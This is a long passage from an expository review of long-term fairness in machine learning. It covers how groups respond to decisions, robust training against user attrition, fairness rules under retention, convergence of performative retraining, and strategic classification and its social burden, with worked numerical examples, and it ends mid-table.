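Workers in this model respond to the standard they expect to face. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, instead modelled how people respond to the last decision about them. As in the lending models, an institution accepts everyone above the cut-off score that maximises its immediate gain, subject to any fairness rule. If α is the share of a group that is qualified, then

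αₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ) g₀ + αₜ g₁

Here g₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified by the next round, and g₁ is the chance that a qualified person remains so. Each is an average over the institution's two possible decisions:

- g₀ = T₀₀ × (share of unqualified people rejected) + T₀₁ × (share of unqualified people accepted)
- g₁ = T₁₀ × (share of qualified people rejected) + T₁₁ × (share of qualified people accepted)

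The four T values are the chances of being qualified in the next round. The first index is 1 for people who are qualified now, and the second is 1 for people the institution accepts.

Acceptance can give people a "leg-up", for example through better training, so that T₀₁ is above T₀₀ and T₁₁ is above T₁₀. It can also reduce their motivation, which reverses both inequalities. In a hypothetical example of the leg-up, unqualified people become qualified with probability T₀₁ = 0.4 after acceptance and T₀₀ = 0.2 after rejection, and qualified people remain qualified with probability T₁₁ = 0.8 after acceptance and T₁₀ = 0.6 after rejection. If a college accepts 80% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified members of a group, 52% of the group will be qualified in the long run. If a fairness rule raises the acceptance rates to 90% and 50%, the long-run share rises to 58%. If the probabilities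 after acceptance and rejection are swapped, the same rule lowers the share from 49% to 44%.

Zhang and colleagues compared the groups' long-run qualification rates with and without each rule, for cases in which those rates settle at a single value:

| How the groups differ | Effect of acceptance | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| They respond differently to decisions | Leg-up | Narrows the gap | Narrows the gap |
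| They respond differently to decisions | Lower motivation | Widens the gap | Widens the gap |
| Unqualified people score lower in one group | Leg-up | Narrows the gap or puts the other group behind | Narrows the gap |
| Scores differ, but qualification rates would be equal without a rule | Either | Creates a gap | Creates a gap |

In the first two rows, equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups. The gap can also stay the same in these cases, and the group that was behind remains behind. The result in the third row holds only if the gain from accepting a qualified person is large enough relative to the loss from accepting an unqualified one.

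The last row describes a rule that makes two groups' qualification rates unequal when they had been equal. If equally qualified people in the two groups have different score distributions, either fairness rule moves the cut-offs away from those that had led to equal rates. If the score distributions are the same, neither rule has this effect.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated lending to Black and white borrowers, starting from real credit scores and assuming that getting a loan makes people more likely to be creditworthy later. When both groups responded to decisions in the same way, demographic parity generally equalised their repayment rates. Equal opportunity could widen the gap if creditworthy people rarely stayed creditworthy after being refused a loan. The T values were assumed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in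 them can reverse a conclusion. Qualification rates may also oscillate and never settle. In a simulation with data on criminal reoffending, they oscillated in 29% of the parameter combinations in which acceptance lowered motivation.

In this model, helping people directly is safer than imposing a fairness rule, because the rule's effect is uncertain. Raising any of the four T values, for instance by supporting rejected applicants, always increases the group's long-run qualification rate.

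### Copying the neighbours

Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, showed that a gap can persist even if both groups face the same standard and respond in the same way. In their main example, a bank lends to isolated communities that differ only in size and in how many people are qualified at the start. People decide whether to become qualified by imitating others in their own community, and they are more likely to copy what is common and what pays. If s is the share of a community that is qualified, and W₁ and W₀ are the average payoffs of being qualified and unqualified, then

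sₜ₊₁ = sₜW₁ / [sₜW₁ + (1 − sₜ)W₀]

This is the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution without mutation. Each round multiplies the odds of being qualified, s/(1 − s), by W₁/W₀. If the bank uses one cut-off score for everyone, W₁/W₀ is the same in every community.

Suppose 60% of one community and 20% of another are qualified, which gives odds of 1.5 and 0.25. If the payoff from qualifying is 20% higher than from not qualifying, the odds rise to 1.8 and 0.3, and the shares to 64% and 23%. The first community's odds remain six times the second's in this and every later round. Meanwhile, the bank lowers its cut-off as more people become qualified, which makes it easier for unqualified people to get a loan. Once the two payoffs are equal, both communities stop changing, and the gap between them remains.

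Equalized odds, a common fairness rule, cannot close this gap. Beyond equal opportunity, it requires the bank to accept the same share of unqualified people in each group. A single cut-off already meets both requirements, so the rule doesn't change the bank's decisions. Demographic parity does change them, but in Raab and Liu's simulation it led to a patronizing equilibrium of the kind Coate and Loury described.

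In Raab and Liu's simulation, the gap between communities closed when the bank chose the most profitable cut-off for each one separately. The bank set a stricter cut-off where fewer people were qualified, which made qualifying more worthwhile there. The opposite happens in Coate and Loury's example, where separate standards maintain the gap and a common standard closes it. Each community in the simulation had only one stable qualification rate to reach, whereas Coate and Loury's example has two, and a stricter standard keeps group B at the lower one.

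Raab and Liu also designed a feedback controller, a procedure that repeatedly measures the gap and adjusts the cut-offs to shrink it. Near the stable equilibrium, the adjustment for group g simplifies to

change in cut-off = ε (s̄ − s_g) / [s_g(1 − s_g)]

where s̄ is the qualification rate of the whole population and ε sets the strength of the intervention. For equally large communities with rates of 60% and 20%, and ε = 0.1, the cut-off falls by 0.08 in the first community and rises by 0.125 in the second. In their simulation, the scores of qualified people had a standard deviation of 1, so these are small changes. The adjustments shrink along with the gap and disappear when the rates are equal, after which a single cut-off keeps them equal.

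One objection is that the controller makes loans harder to get in the community that is already behind. Raab and Liu point out that the bank could give up some profit and lower all its cut-offs together, so that it still accepts everyone it would have accepted under the single cut-off. They also consider strict isolation the weakest assumption of their model, and expect that even a little imitation between communities would close the gap without a controller.

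### A temporary rule with a lasting effect

A quota that applies only at the start of a career may avoid the patronizing equilibrium. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, divided the labour market into two stages. Firms must first hire the same share of each group for entry-level jobs. They then hire people with good performance records, without a quota.

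In Hu and Chen's model, groups start with the same distribution of ability but different reputations. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done good work. A better reputation makes it easier for the next generation to invest in education, for example by giving them access to more resources. Under the entry rule, firms select equally able people from both groups, although those from the disadvantaged group have invested less at first. Some of these entrants do good work, which improves their group's reputation, so the next generation can invest more. Hu and Chen proved that the gap shrinks until both groups have the same reputation. The effect is lasting because firms would by then hire equal shares of both groups without the rule.

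The rule works here partly because firms can see how much each worker has invested. Someone who invests nothing cannot get an entry-level job, so a lower standard for one group doesn't reward its members for investing nothing. Entrants must also perform well to get a permanent job. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, employers see only the result of an imperfect test, and the quota applies to the good job itself.

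The proof also requires that a gap in reputation between groups cause a gap in qualifications no larger than itself. If reputation had a stronger effect, the groups might not converge. Hu and Chen add that hiring outcomes need not meet any standard of fairness while the groups are converging.

They found that if firms want more skilled workers than they can find, the final state can be better for the disadvantaged group than it would be without the rule, and no worse for the advantaged group. Some members of the advantaged group lose entry-level jobs, but they would not have performed well enough to get permanent ones. The comparison therefore leaves out any wages they lose at the entry stage.

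### Gaps that chance recreates

Hu and Chen's model tracks averages and leaves out luck. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, studied two identical groups in which luck matters. People are either "high" or "low" types, and a college with limited places admits high types first, treating both groups equally. Graduates become high types with probability p. High types who are not admitted stay high with a probability smaller than p, and low types who are not admitted stay low.

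If the college has places for 30% of the population and p is 90%, high types will make up 27% of each group on average in the long run. The groups do not stay equal, however, because by chance more graduates succeed in one group than in the other, and their success helps the next generation of that group get in. Near the long-run average, a gap shrinks by about 14% per generation, so it takes roughly five generations to halve, and new gaps keep appearing in the meantime.

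These gaps are largest in small populations competing for few places. With 100 people in each group and places for 10% of the population, the largest gap over 100 generations was typically about half the gap that would exist if every high type belonged to one group. In large populations, chance gaps become negligible. The problem therefore matters more for a prestigious fellowship or promotions within a firm than for a national university system.

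A small advantage for the leading group makes the gap permanent. Suppose that members of this group who don't get into college still have a 3% chance of being high types, perhaps because they have more successful friends, while rejected members of the other group have no chance. With the same college, the leading group settles at about 35% high types and the other at about 20%. If the leading group's chance is 15% or more, the trailing group eventually has no high types and no college places.

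Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 500 people per group and a continuous scale of ability. Giving rejected members of the leading group an average boost of 0.06 standard deviations of initial ability was enough for that group to get about 60% of the places.

Reaching parity once may therefore not be enough to justify abolishing a fairness rule. In Hu and Chen's model, a gap in reputation between groups can persist indefinitely when hiring ignores group membership. If such a gap reopened by chance after the entry rule ended, it might not close again. A rule kept in force would cost firms nothing while the groups were equal and would take effect again if they drifted apart.

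### Evidence on study effort

Preferential rules discourage investment in some models but not in others. Most of the available evidence from students suggests that these rules increase effort. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024) studied a US Supreme Court ruling that reinstated affirmative action in college admissions in three states. In Texas, racial gaps in school grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. The improvements among minority students were concentrated in the top half of the test-score distribution, where the policy most increased the reward for studying. Nationwide test data also showed positive effects on white students.

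Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, ran a randomised experiment with pupils in grades 5 to 8. They paid pupils based on their mathematics exam results relative to their competitors', and tracked their use of a study website. A rule favouring disadvantaged pupils increased effort and exam performance for most of those it targeted. Cotton and colleagues attribute this to reduced discouragement, since pupils who had seemed bound to lose now had a reason to try. The most able of the targeted pupils did worse, as one would expect if the rule made success too easy for them.

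Laboratory evidence also suggests that hiring incentives can change employers' behaviour. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) created a small labour market in which firms discriminated against one group of workers. While firms received subsidies for hiring these workers, the discrimination nearly disappeared.

The two studies of students measured effort while a preferential rule was in effect, so they cannot show whether the gains would last after the rule ended. They also concern exams and college admissions, where students can see how studying improves their chances. An applicant who doesn't know what a hiring algorithm rewards may respond less to a preferential rule.

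## Training for the worst-served group when dissatisfied users leave

Unlike the job seekers and students in the models above, people who use speech recognition or a predictive keyboard can leave a system that serves them badly. If the worst-served users leave first, the next version has even less data on their group, which creates a sampling loop. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) asked whether a different training objective could stop this loop, even if the operator doesn't know which group any user belongs to.

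Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all users. A small group has little influence on this average, so a model can have a low average loss and still work badly for that group. Hashimoto and colleagues instead used distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimises the highest loss across a set of plausible populations.

### How an equal start becomes unequal

In their model, group k has λₖ users, and in each round some leave and others arrive:

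λₖ,ₜ₊₁ = λₖ,ₜ ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Rₖ is the group's average loss, bₖ is the number of newcomers, and ν(Rₖ) is the share of the group's users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

Suppose a voice assistant talks to everyone at the same speed θ. On a scale where 0 is the standard speed, group A prefers +1 and group B prefers −1. A user's loss is the squared distance between θ and their preferred speed, and each round the user leaves with probability loss/4. Each group also gains 250 newcomers per round. If both groups have 1,000 users, the average loss is lowest at θ = 0. Everyone then has a loss of 1, so a quarter of each group leaves and the newcomers replace them.

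Suppose that by chance A has 1,100 users and B has 900. Ordinary training sets θ to the average preference, which is 0.10. The loss falls to 0.81 in A and rises to 1.21 in B, so 20% of A's users and 30% of B's leave. The table shows both groups over four rounds. Robust training keeps θ at 0 throughout, as explained below.

| Round | θ, average-loss training | A, average-loss training | B, average-loss training | A, robust training | B, robust training |
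|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 1,100 | 900 | 1,100 | 900 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1,127 | 878 | 1,075 | 925 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1,161 | 850 | 1,056 | 944 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1,204 | 817 | 1,042 | 958 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1,257 | 777 | 1,032 | 968 |

Under average-loss training, the gap between the groups grows by about a quarter per round. Eventually B has few members besides its 250 newcomers, nearly all of whom leave after one round. Under robust training, the gap shrinks by a quarter per round.

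A single evaluation at the start would slightly favour average-loss training, with an average loss of 0.99 against 1.00. Over the next four rounds, its average loss falls to 0.94 because a larger share of the remaining users belongs to A. Meanwhile, the loss in B rises from 1.21 to 1.53.

Hashimoto and colleagues derived a general condition for this kind of instability. If k groups start with equal sizes and equal losses, average-loss training makes the equality unstable when

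s > k(1 − ν) / |ν′|

Here s measures how strongly the groups' losses react to a change in the mix of users, ν is the share who stay, and ν′ is the change in that share per unit of loss. In the example, s is 4 and the right-hand side is 2 × 0.25/0.25 = 2, so small differences grow. If users were less sensitive to loss, with ν′ = −0.1 instead of −0.25, the right-hand side would be 5 and small differences would shrink.

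Some losses are worse than squared distance. If the assistant minimised absolute distance instead, the best θ would jump to the larger group's preference as soon as the group sizes differed, and no retention function could then keep the groups equal in size.

### How DRO protects a group without identifying it

Let P be the distribution of the current users' data. DRO considers every distribution Q within a distance r of P and takes the highest average loss among them:

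R_DRO(θ; r) = max E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)], over all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r

Training then chooses the θ that minimises R_DRO. The distance is the chi-squared divergence, D(Q‖P) = E_P[(w − 1)²], where w is the factor by which Q reweights an example.

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of users. A population of only this minority gives its members five times their present weight and everyone else zero weight. If the two groups' data don't overlap, the distance is 0.2 × (5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0 − 1)² = 4, and any overlap makes it smaller. If r is at least 4, this population is in the set, so the minority's average loss can't exceed R_DRO. The same bound holds for every other group that makes up at least 20% of users, so the operator doesn't need group labels.

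Hashimoto and colleagues set r = (1/α_min − 1)², where α_min is the smallest share a group is assumed to have. A minimum share of 20% gives r = 16, which leaves a wide margin. In the voice example, the worst population is then whichever group has the higher loss, and θ = 0 minimizes that loss.

To make the problem easier to compute, they rewrote it as minimising C√E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²] + η over both θ and a threshold η, where C increases with r. Examples with a loss below η add nothing to the expectation, and each of the others contributes the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds η. The bound is tight in the voice example because everyone in a group has the same loss. It can be loose if a generally well-served group contains a few people with very high losses, since training then concentrates on them.

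Protecting the minority in one round doesn't guarantee that it will still be large enough to protect in the next. Suppose 30% of newcomers belong to the minority, α_min is 20%, and no group keeps more than 90% of its users. The minority will then stay above 20% if its loss is low enough that 85% of its members remain. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that such a condition is hard to verify.

They also simulated a classification problem in which two equally large groups began with similar, high accuracy. Under average-loss training, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while robust training kept it at about 80%. Robust training designed for a minority of 20% still gave 75% accuracy to a group that made up only 1% of users.

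### The text-prediction experiment

To test the method with people, Hashimoto and colleagues built an autocomplete system that suggested the next word of a tweet. They trained it on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions from 10% to 90% African-American English. For each mixture, they trained one system with average loss and one with DRO, which gave ten systems.

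They recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person retyped ten tweets from one of the two dialects with the help of one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers fitted curves to the answers and used the curves to simulate many rounds of departures and retraining.

In the simulation, DRO raised the median satisfaction of the minority-dialect group from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with only a slight decrease for the other group. The growing difference in user numbers between the two methods suggests a lasting effect. However, people who say they would keep using a keyboard may not do so, and these participants typed assigned tweets, not their own. Their comments suggest that they cared more about how well the keyboard completed slang than common words,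 so the loss used in training was only a rough measure of satisfaction.

### Fairness rules and the reasons people leave

Hashimoto and colleagues consider DRO unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination. Operators can apply explicit fairness rules to those decisions instead. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) studied how such rules affect group sizes when people can leave. In each round of their model, a system chooses the cut-off scores that satisfy the rule with the fewest total errors, then accepts people who score above them.

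They compared four rules:

- Both groups have the same cut-off.
- Both have the same acceptance rate, which is demographic parity.
- Both have the same acceptance rate among unqualified people. Zhang and colleagues call this equal opportunity, and state that their analysis is essentially the same for the usual version, which concerns qualified people.
- Both have the same error rate, which they call equalized loss.

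Suppose people leave because of errors, as they might with a medical diagnostic tool. Under any of the first three rules, changing one group's cut-off forces a change in the other's, so the cut-offs must be a compromise between those that suit each group best. The larger group contributes more errors to the total, so the compromise moves towards the cut-off that suits that group. More of its members then stay, which moves the compromise further towards them.

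Zhang and colleagues proved that, if the groups start in proportion to their newcomers and both are growing, a share that starts to fall keeps falling. The ratio of the groups' sizes finally settles at

N_A / N_B = (b_A / b_B) × (1 − ν_B) / (1 − ν_A)

If groups A and B gain equal numbers of newcomers and their retention rates settle at 95% and 50%, A ends up ten times as large as B. Newcomers keep B from disappearing unless almost nobody leaves A.

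Equalized loss avoids this outcome because equal error rates lead to equal retention. In simulations, it was the only one of the four rules that kept group sizes proportional to each group's number of newcomers. Under the other three, one group usually dominated, sometimes even the one with fewer newcomers.

Equal shares can be a poor measure of success, though. Suppose the lowest possible error rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, everyone affected by an error leaves, and each group gains 100 newcomers per round. If the operator sets the best cut-off for each group separately, A settles at 1,000 users and B at 500. Equalized loss can't reduce B's error rate below 20%, so it raises A's to 20%. Both groups then settle at 500, so the shares are equal, but B has no more users than it had with separate cut-offs.

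The best rule also depends on why people leave. If applicants leave because the system rejects them, demographic parity equalizes departures. Zhang and colleagues also considered people who stay if the system accepts many more qualified than unqualified members of their group. That gap, as a share of the group, equals the group's qualified share minus its error rate. If 70% of A and 50% of B are qualified and the error rate is 20% in both, the gaps are 50 and 30 percentage points, so B loses a larger share of its members even under equalized loss.

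A rule keeps the groups in proportion only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. Zhang and colleagues give a procedure for finding such a rule, but the procedure requires a model of how people respond, which operators often lack. In their own test with an income dataset, they had to assume a pattern of departures because the data recorded none.

### Loan applicants who watch their friends

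People may also leave because of how a system treats others. Dankloff and colleagues simulated this for loans in an undated workshop paper that cites work from 2025.

Each simulated applicant knows ten others, eight of them from the same group. A rejected applicant leaves if they could have repaid and the bank also rejected them in the previous round, or if, among the people they know, the bank rejects their own group more often than the other. Applicants whom the bank correctly rejects as likely defaulters leave too.

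The simulation ran for five rounds. It included demographic parity, equal opportunity, and a causal rule under which an applicant's group must not affect their chance of approval at a chosen future date. "Long-term unfairness" in the table measures how far the groups' outcomes diverge as the bank's decisions accumulate, where 0 is perfectly fair.

| Bank's rule | Applicants remaining in round 5 | Gap in retention, round 2 | Gap in retention, round 5 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 |
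|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Causal rule | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

Demographic parity and equal opportunity reduced the retention gap throughout, but both increased long-term unfairness. Demographic parity also changed which group left faster.

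The bank without a rule looked fairer when applicants could leave than when everyone had to stay. This was survivorship bias, because the poor outcomes of disadvantaged applicants who left no longer counted. When everyone had to stay, which removed this bias, the bank without a rule still had less long-term unfairness than the banks that followed the two standard rules.

The causal rule and the measure of long-term unfairness come from the same earlier study, which makes the rule's advantage less surprising. Dankloff and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they have not yet tested other network sizes or mixtures of friends. At least three-quarters of applicants left within four rounds under every rule, so the results describe a market with extremely high turnover.

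### People whom the uncertainty set misses

The set of populations that DRO covers is called its uncertainty set. With the chi-squared distance, this set contains only reweighted versions of the current data, so it can't represent a group that has left completely. This form of DRO can therefore help prevent a group from leaving, but it can't respond once the whole group has left.

A group that is smaller than the operator expected still gets some protection. Suppose B makes up 1% of the voice assistant's users, but the operator chose r = 16, which is meant to protect groups of at least 20%. The worst population in the set then gives B at most 41% of the weight, and training sets θ to 0.18. B's loss is 1.40, which is higher than A's 0.67 but far below the 3.92 it would have under average-loss training.

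The model can also change the behaviour of people who stay. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) account for this by building the uncertainty set around a forecast of how people will respond to each possible model. The model's loss after deployment is then guaranteed not to exceed the worst-case loss over the set, but only if the set includes people's true response.

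A larger set covers more possible responses but makes the model more cautious. In Xue and Sun's experiment with synthetic data, stronger robustness narrowed the gap between a majority and a minority but raised the overall loss. They chose the level of robustness so that the minority's loss would be at most 25% higher than the majority's. This required a small sample with known group membership, although DRO was intended to work without such data.

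### Faulty records that look like a minority

DRO gives more weight to examples with high losses, whether they come from a badly served minority or from mistakes in the data. Suppose 55 of the voice assistant's 100 records come from users who prefer +1, 43 come from users who prefer −1, and two are faulty and show a preference of +5.

Average-loss training sets θ to 0.22, which gives A a loss of 0.61 and B a loss of 1.49. DRO with r = 16 sets θ to 2, a speed halfway between B's preference and the faulty records. A's loss is then 1 and B's is 9, far above the level of 4 at which nobody stays, so two bad records are enough here to make robust training drive out the group it was meant to protect.

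Experiments with real data showed a milder form of this problem. In *DORO* (2021), the accuracy of models trained with DRO jumped up and down during training, both on average and for the worst-served demographic group, even though the training loss fell steadily. Once the researchers removed outliers, DRO became accurate and stable. *Contextures* (2025) describes similar experiments with COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and concludes that outliers harm DRO much more than average-loss training.

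A modified version of DRO that discounts suspected outliers was more stable in these experiments. But a small minority with high losses can look just like a set of outliers, and discounting it removes the protection DRO was meant to provide. Hashimoto and colleagues had already noted this conflict and left open whether any algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

### Retraining that does not settle

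Robust retraining, like the ordinary retraining studied in performative prediction, may fail to converge. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) proved in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it converges if the worst-case loss meets conditions like those for ordinary retraining. Their conditions also include a factor ω, which measures how much the worst-case population moves when the actual population moves.

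Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, criticised these assumptions about the worst case as unrealistic. They studied uncertainty sets for which DRO amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on large parameters. The penalty adds curvature ρ to the objective, so robust retraining can converge where ordinary retraining is not guaranteed to.

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, used sets that allow examples to move to values not yet in the data. The condition for their guarantee can be written as aε + c < γ, where aε reflects people's response to the model and c reflects how much the worst-case examples change when the model does. Since c doesn't depend on people's response, the guarantee can fail even if nobody responds.

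The table compares the conditions using invented values. As before, ε is how strongly people respond, γ is the curvature of the objective, and β is the sensitivity of its gradient.

| Training | Convergence is guaranteed if | Example with γ = 1 and β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | ε < γ/β | ε < 0.5 |
| DRO, Peet-Pare and colleagues | ωε < γ/β | ε < 0.25 if ω = 2 |
| DRO, Jia and colleagues | ε < (γ + ρ)/β | ε < 0.75 if ρ = 0.5 |
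| DRO, Wang and colleagues | aε + c < γ | ε < 0.3 if a = 2 and c = 0.4 |

Farina and Perdomo point out that decisions based on a cut-off often violate such conditions, because a tiny change in the model can flip a decision and abruptly change how people respond. Even when the conditions hold, the model only approaches the stable point, and operators stop once the changes are small enough, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes for ordinary retraining.

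All three teams tested their methods on a credit dataset, with simulated borrowers who changed their data to look more creditworthy. Peet-Pare and colleagues found that neither ordinary nor robust retraining converged when borrowers responded most strongly. Jia and colleagues found that robust retraining converged faster than ordinary retraining when the response was weak, but diverged when it was too strong. The method of Wang and colleagues converged within 20 rounds at every response strength they tried. A version that needed less computation, because it adjusted the model in small steps instead of refitting it fully, began to oscillate at the highest strength.

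Convergence also hurts the majority. Peet-Pare and colleagues created synthetic data in which 80% of people belonged to one group and no simple model could classify both groups well. With a weak response, 30 rounds of ordinary retraining gave 89% accuracy for the majority and 54% for the minority. Robust retraining gave 69% and 67%, and overall accuracy fell from 83% to 68%. Nobody could leave in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the minority's gain would have kept more people than the majority's loss would have driven away.

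### Evidence from deployed systems

None of the studies cited here shows that robust training caused either a reversal or a lasting benefit in a deployed system. The autocomplete experiment comes closest because real people used the models, but each person used only one system once. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the later rounds because they considered a live experiment too expensive.

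## Making classifiers resistant to gaming

Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for many populations it might be applied to. An institution can also prepare specifically for applicants to inflate their scores once they know how it judges them, usually by adopting a stricter rule.

Researchers study this precaution with a model called strategic classification. According to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), Moritz Hardt and colleagues formalised it in 2016. The institution first publishes its rule, and applicants then change their features (the information the rule uses) whenever the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the change. The admissions simulation by D'Amour and colleagues has a similar structure.

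### Moving the cut-off from 60 to 70

Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose score without gaming is at least 60. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and each added point costs $100, for example in fees for extra accounts that make the applicant look creditworthy. Nobody will add more than 10 points, and the added points don't make anyone more likely to repay.

If the cut-off is 60, applicants with scores in the 50s buy enough points to reach it. The bank therefore raises the cut-off to 70, and these applicants give up. Applicants with scores in the 60s now have to buy points, while those with 70 or more still don't. The bank again lends to exactly the people it wanted, but someone with an honest score of 62 has to spend $800 on points to get a loan that they would have got under the old cut-off without buying any.

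A one-shot evaluation on honest scores would make the new cut-off look like a mistake, because the cut-off would reject everyone who scored in the 60s. An evaluation after people respond to the cut-off would show perfect accuracy, but neither evaluation would count the $800.

The table adds two groups of 100 creditworthy applicants each. Of these, 20 in group A and 60 in group B have scores in the 60s. Another 100 applicants are not creditworthy and have scores in the 50s. Scores are evenly spread within each band.

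| Cut-off | Loans to people who are not creditworthy | Average cost to creditworthy people in A | Average cost to creditworthy people in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 65 | 50 | $25 | $75 | $50 |
| 70 | 0 | $100 | $300 | $200 |

### The burden on qualified people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost in this table the social burden. For a rule f, it is

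B₊(f) = E[lowest cost of reaching a score that f accepts | Y = 1]

where Y = 1 means that the person is qualified. The difference between two groups' burdens is the social gap.

Milli and colleagues assumed that looking more qualified always takes some effort and that looking less qualified takes none. Under this assumption, accuracy rises with the cut-off up to some point and then falls. In the example, it peaks at a cut-off of 70, because a higher one would exclude creditworthy people in the low 60s. They proved that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a larger burden, because only a higher cut-off keeps the gamers out, and honest people need more effort to reach it.

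An institution doesn't have to choose the most accurate cut-off. After a natural disaster, for instance, people in real need may find it very hard to change how they look to an aid organisation, yet false claims use up scarce supplies. Milli and colleagues suggest an intermediate cut-off in such cases. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a way to include social outcomes in training, so the designer can decide how much accuracy to give up for better outcomes.

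The social gap widens as the cut-off rises if qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores, as in the table. It also widens if both groups have the same scores but each extra point costs one group more. If B's costs are κ times A's, the gap is (κ − 1) times A's burden, so it grows as A's burden grows.

To illustrate this, Milli and colleagues used the same credit scores as Liu and colleagues, rescaled to 0–100, where lenders typically require 58 for their best interest rates. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Assuming each extra point costs a fixed amount, the gap in burden grew with every increase in the cut-off, and it grew faster if points cost Black borrowers more. The difference in scores comes from the data, but Milli and colleagues assumed the cost per point and did not observe anyone gaming.

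Whether the gap grows as the cut-off rises also depends on the measure of burden. Social burden counts the full cost of reaching the cut-off, even for people who would give up instead. If the measure counts only what people actually lose, the burden still rises with the cut-off, but the gap may not.

### Unequal costs and a subsidy that backfires

Suppose a point costs members of group B $200, so they can afford only five. The right cut-off is 70 for A and 65 for B. If the bank has to use one cut-off for everyone and chooses 67, it lends to uncreditworthy people in A with honest scores of 57 to 59 and refuses creditworthy people in B with honest scores of 60 or 61.

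*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. When gaming is easier for one group, any sensible common rule errs only by accepting unqualified people from that group and rejecting qualified people from the other. The proof holds whether the standard that would apply without gaming is the same for both groups or lower for the group that finds gaming harder.

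Hu and colleagues constructed a case in which an obvious remedy, paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs, leaves both groups worse off. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in group A are qualified at 40 or above, and people in group B, the disadvantaged group, at 30 or above. Costs rise nonlinearly and are higher for B.

| | Without subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of B's costs paid by the institution | 0% | 44% |
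| Cut-off | 39.8 | 54.6 |
| Lowest honest score accepted in A | 27.2 | 40 |
| Lowest honest score accepted in B | 30 | 34.8 |
| Cost to a B applicant with an honest score of 35, as a share of the value of acceptance | 47% | 99% |

The subsidy makes it cheaper for B to reach a high cut-off, so the institution can raise the cut-off to keep out unqualified people from A. The higher cut-off hurts B more than the subsidy helps. An applicant from B with a score of 35 pays about twice as much as before, and qualified people with scores between 30 and 34.8 no longer get in. Only the institution is better off, so if the subsidy was meant to help B, it has the opposite effect.

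Hu and colleagues found similar cases with linear costs, and even when the institution considered wrongful rejections twice as bad as wrongful acceptances. But they stress that subsidies don't always backfire. The harm comes from the higher cut-off, and an institution can avoid it by keeping its old cut-off when it introduces the subsidy.

### Fairness rules when people can game

A fairness rule chosen on honest scores can also have the opposite effect once people respond. Suppose these are the shares of each group at or above three honest scores:

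| Honest score | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 60 or more | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 70 or more | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

A bank that wants to lend to two groups at similar rates would choose a cut-off score of 70 over 60 if the gap between the groups' lending rates were 10 percentage points at 70 and 30 at 60. But if all applicants can raise their scores by 10 points, a cut-off of 70 admits everyone with an honest score of at least 60, and the gap is 30 percentage points. A cut-off of 60 would have produced a gap of 10. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) proves that manipulation can make a classifier trained to be fair less fair than one trained only for accuracy. Keeping the fairness constraint secret can also lead to the rejection of qualified people, according to *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026).

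Fairness rules also change how many people try to game a classifier. *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation* (Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) studies cheating that has a fixed price and an uncertain result, such as paying a qualified person to sit an exam. Cheating helps most when the cut-off is moderate. If the cut-off is very low, an unqualified person will probably pass anyway, and if it is very high, even the stand-in will probably fail.

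In the invented example below, unqualified people score 50 on average and qualified people score 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The price of a stand-in is uniformly distributed across people, from zero to the value of acceptance.

| Cut-off | Unqualified person's chance of passing | Stand-in's chance of passing | Share of unqualified people who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84% | 100% | 16% |
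| 45 | 69% | 99% | 30% |
| 60 | 16% | 84% | 68% |
| 70 | 2% | 50% | 48% |

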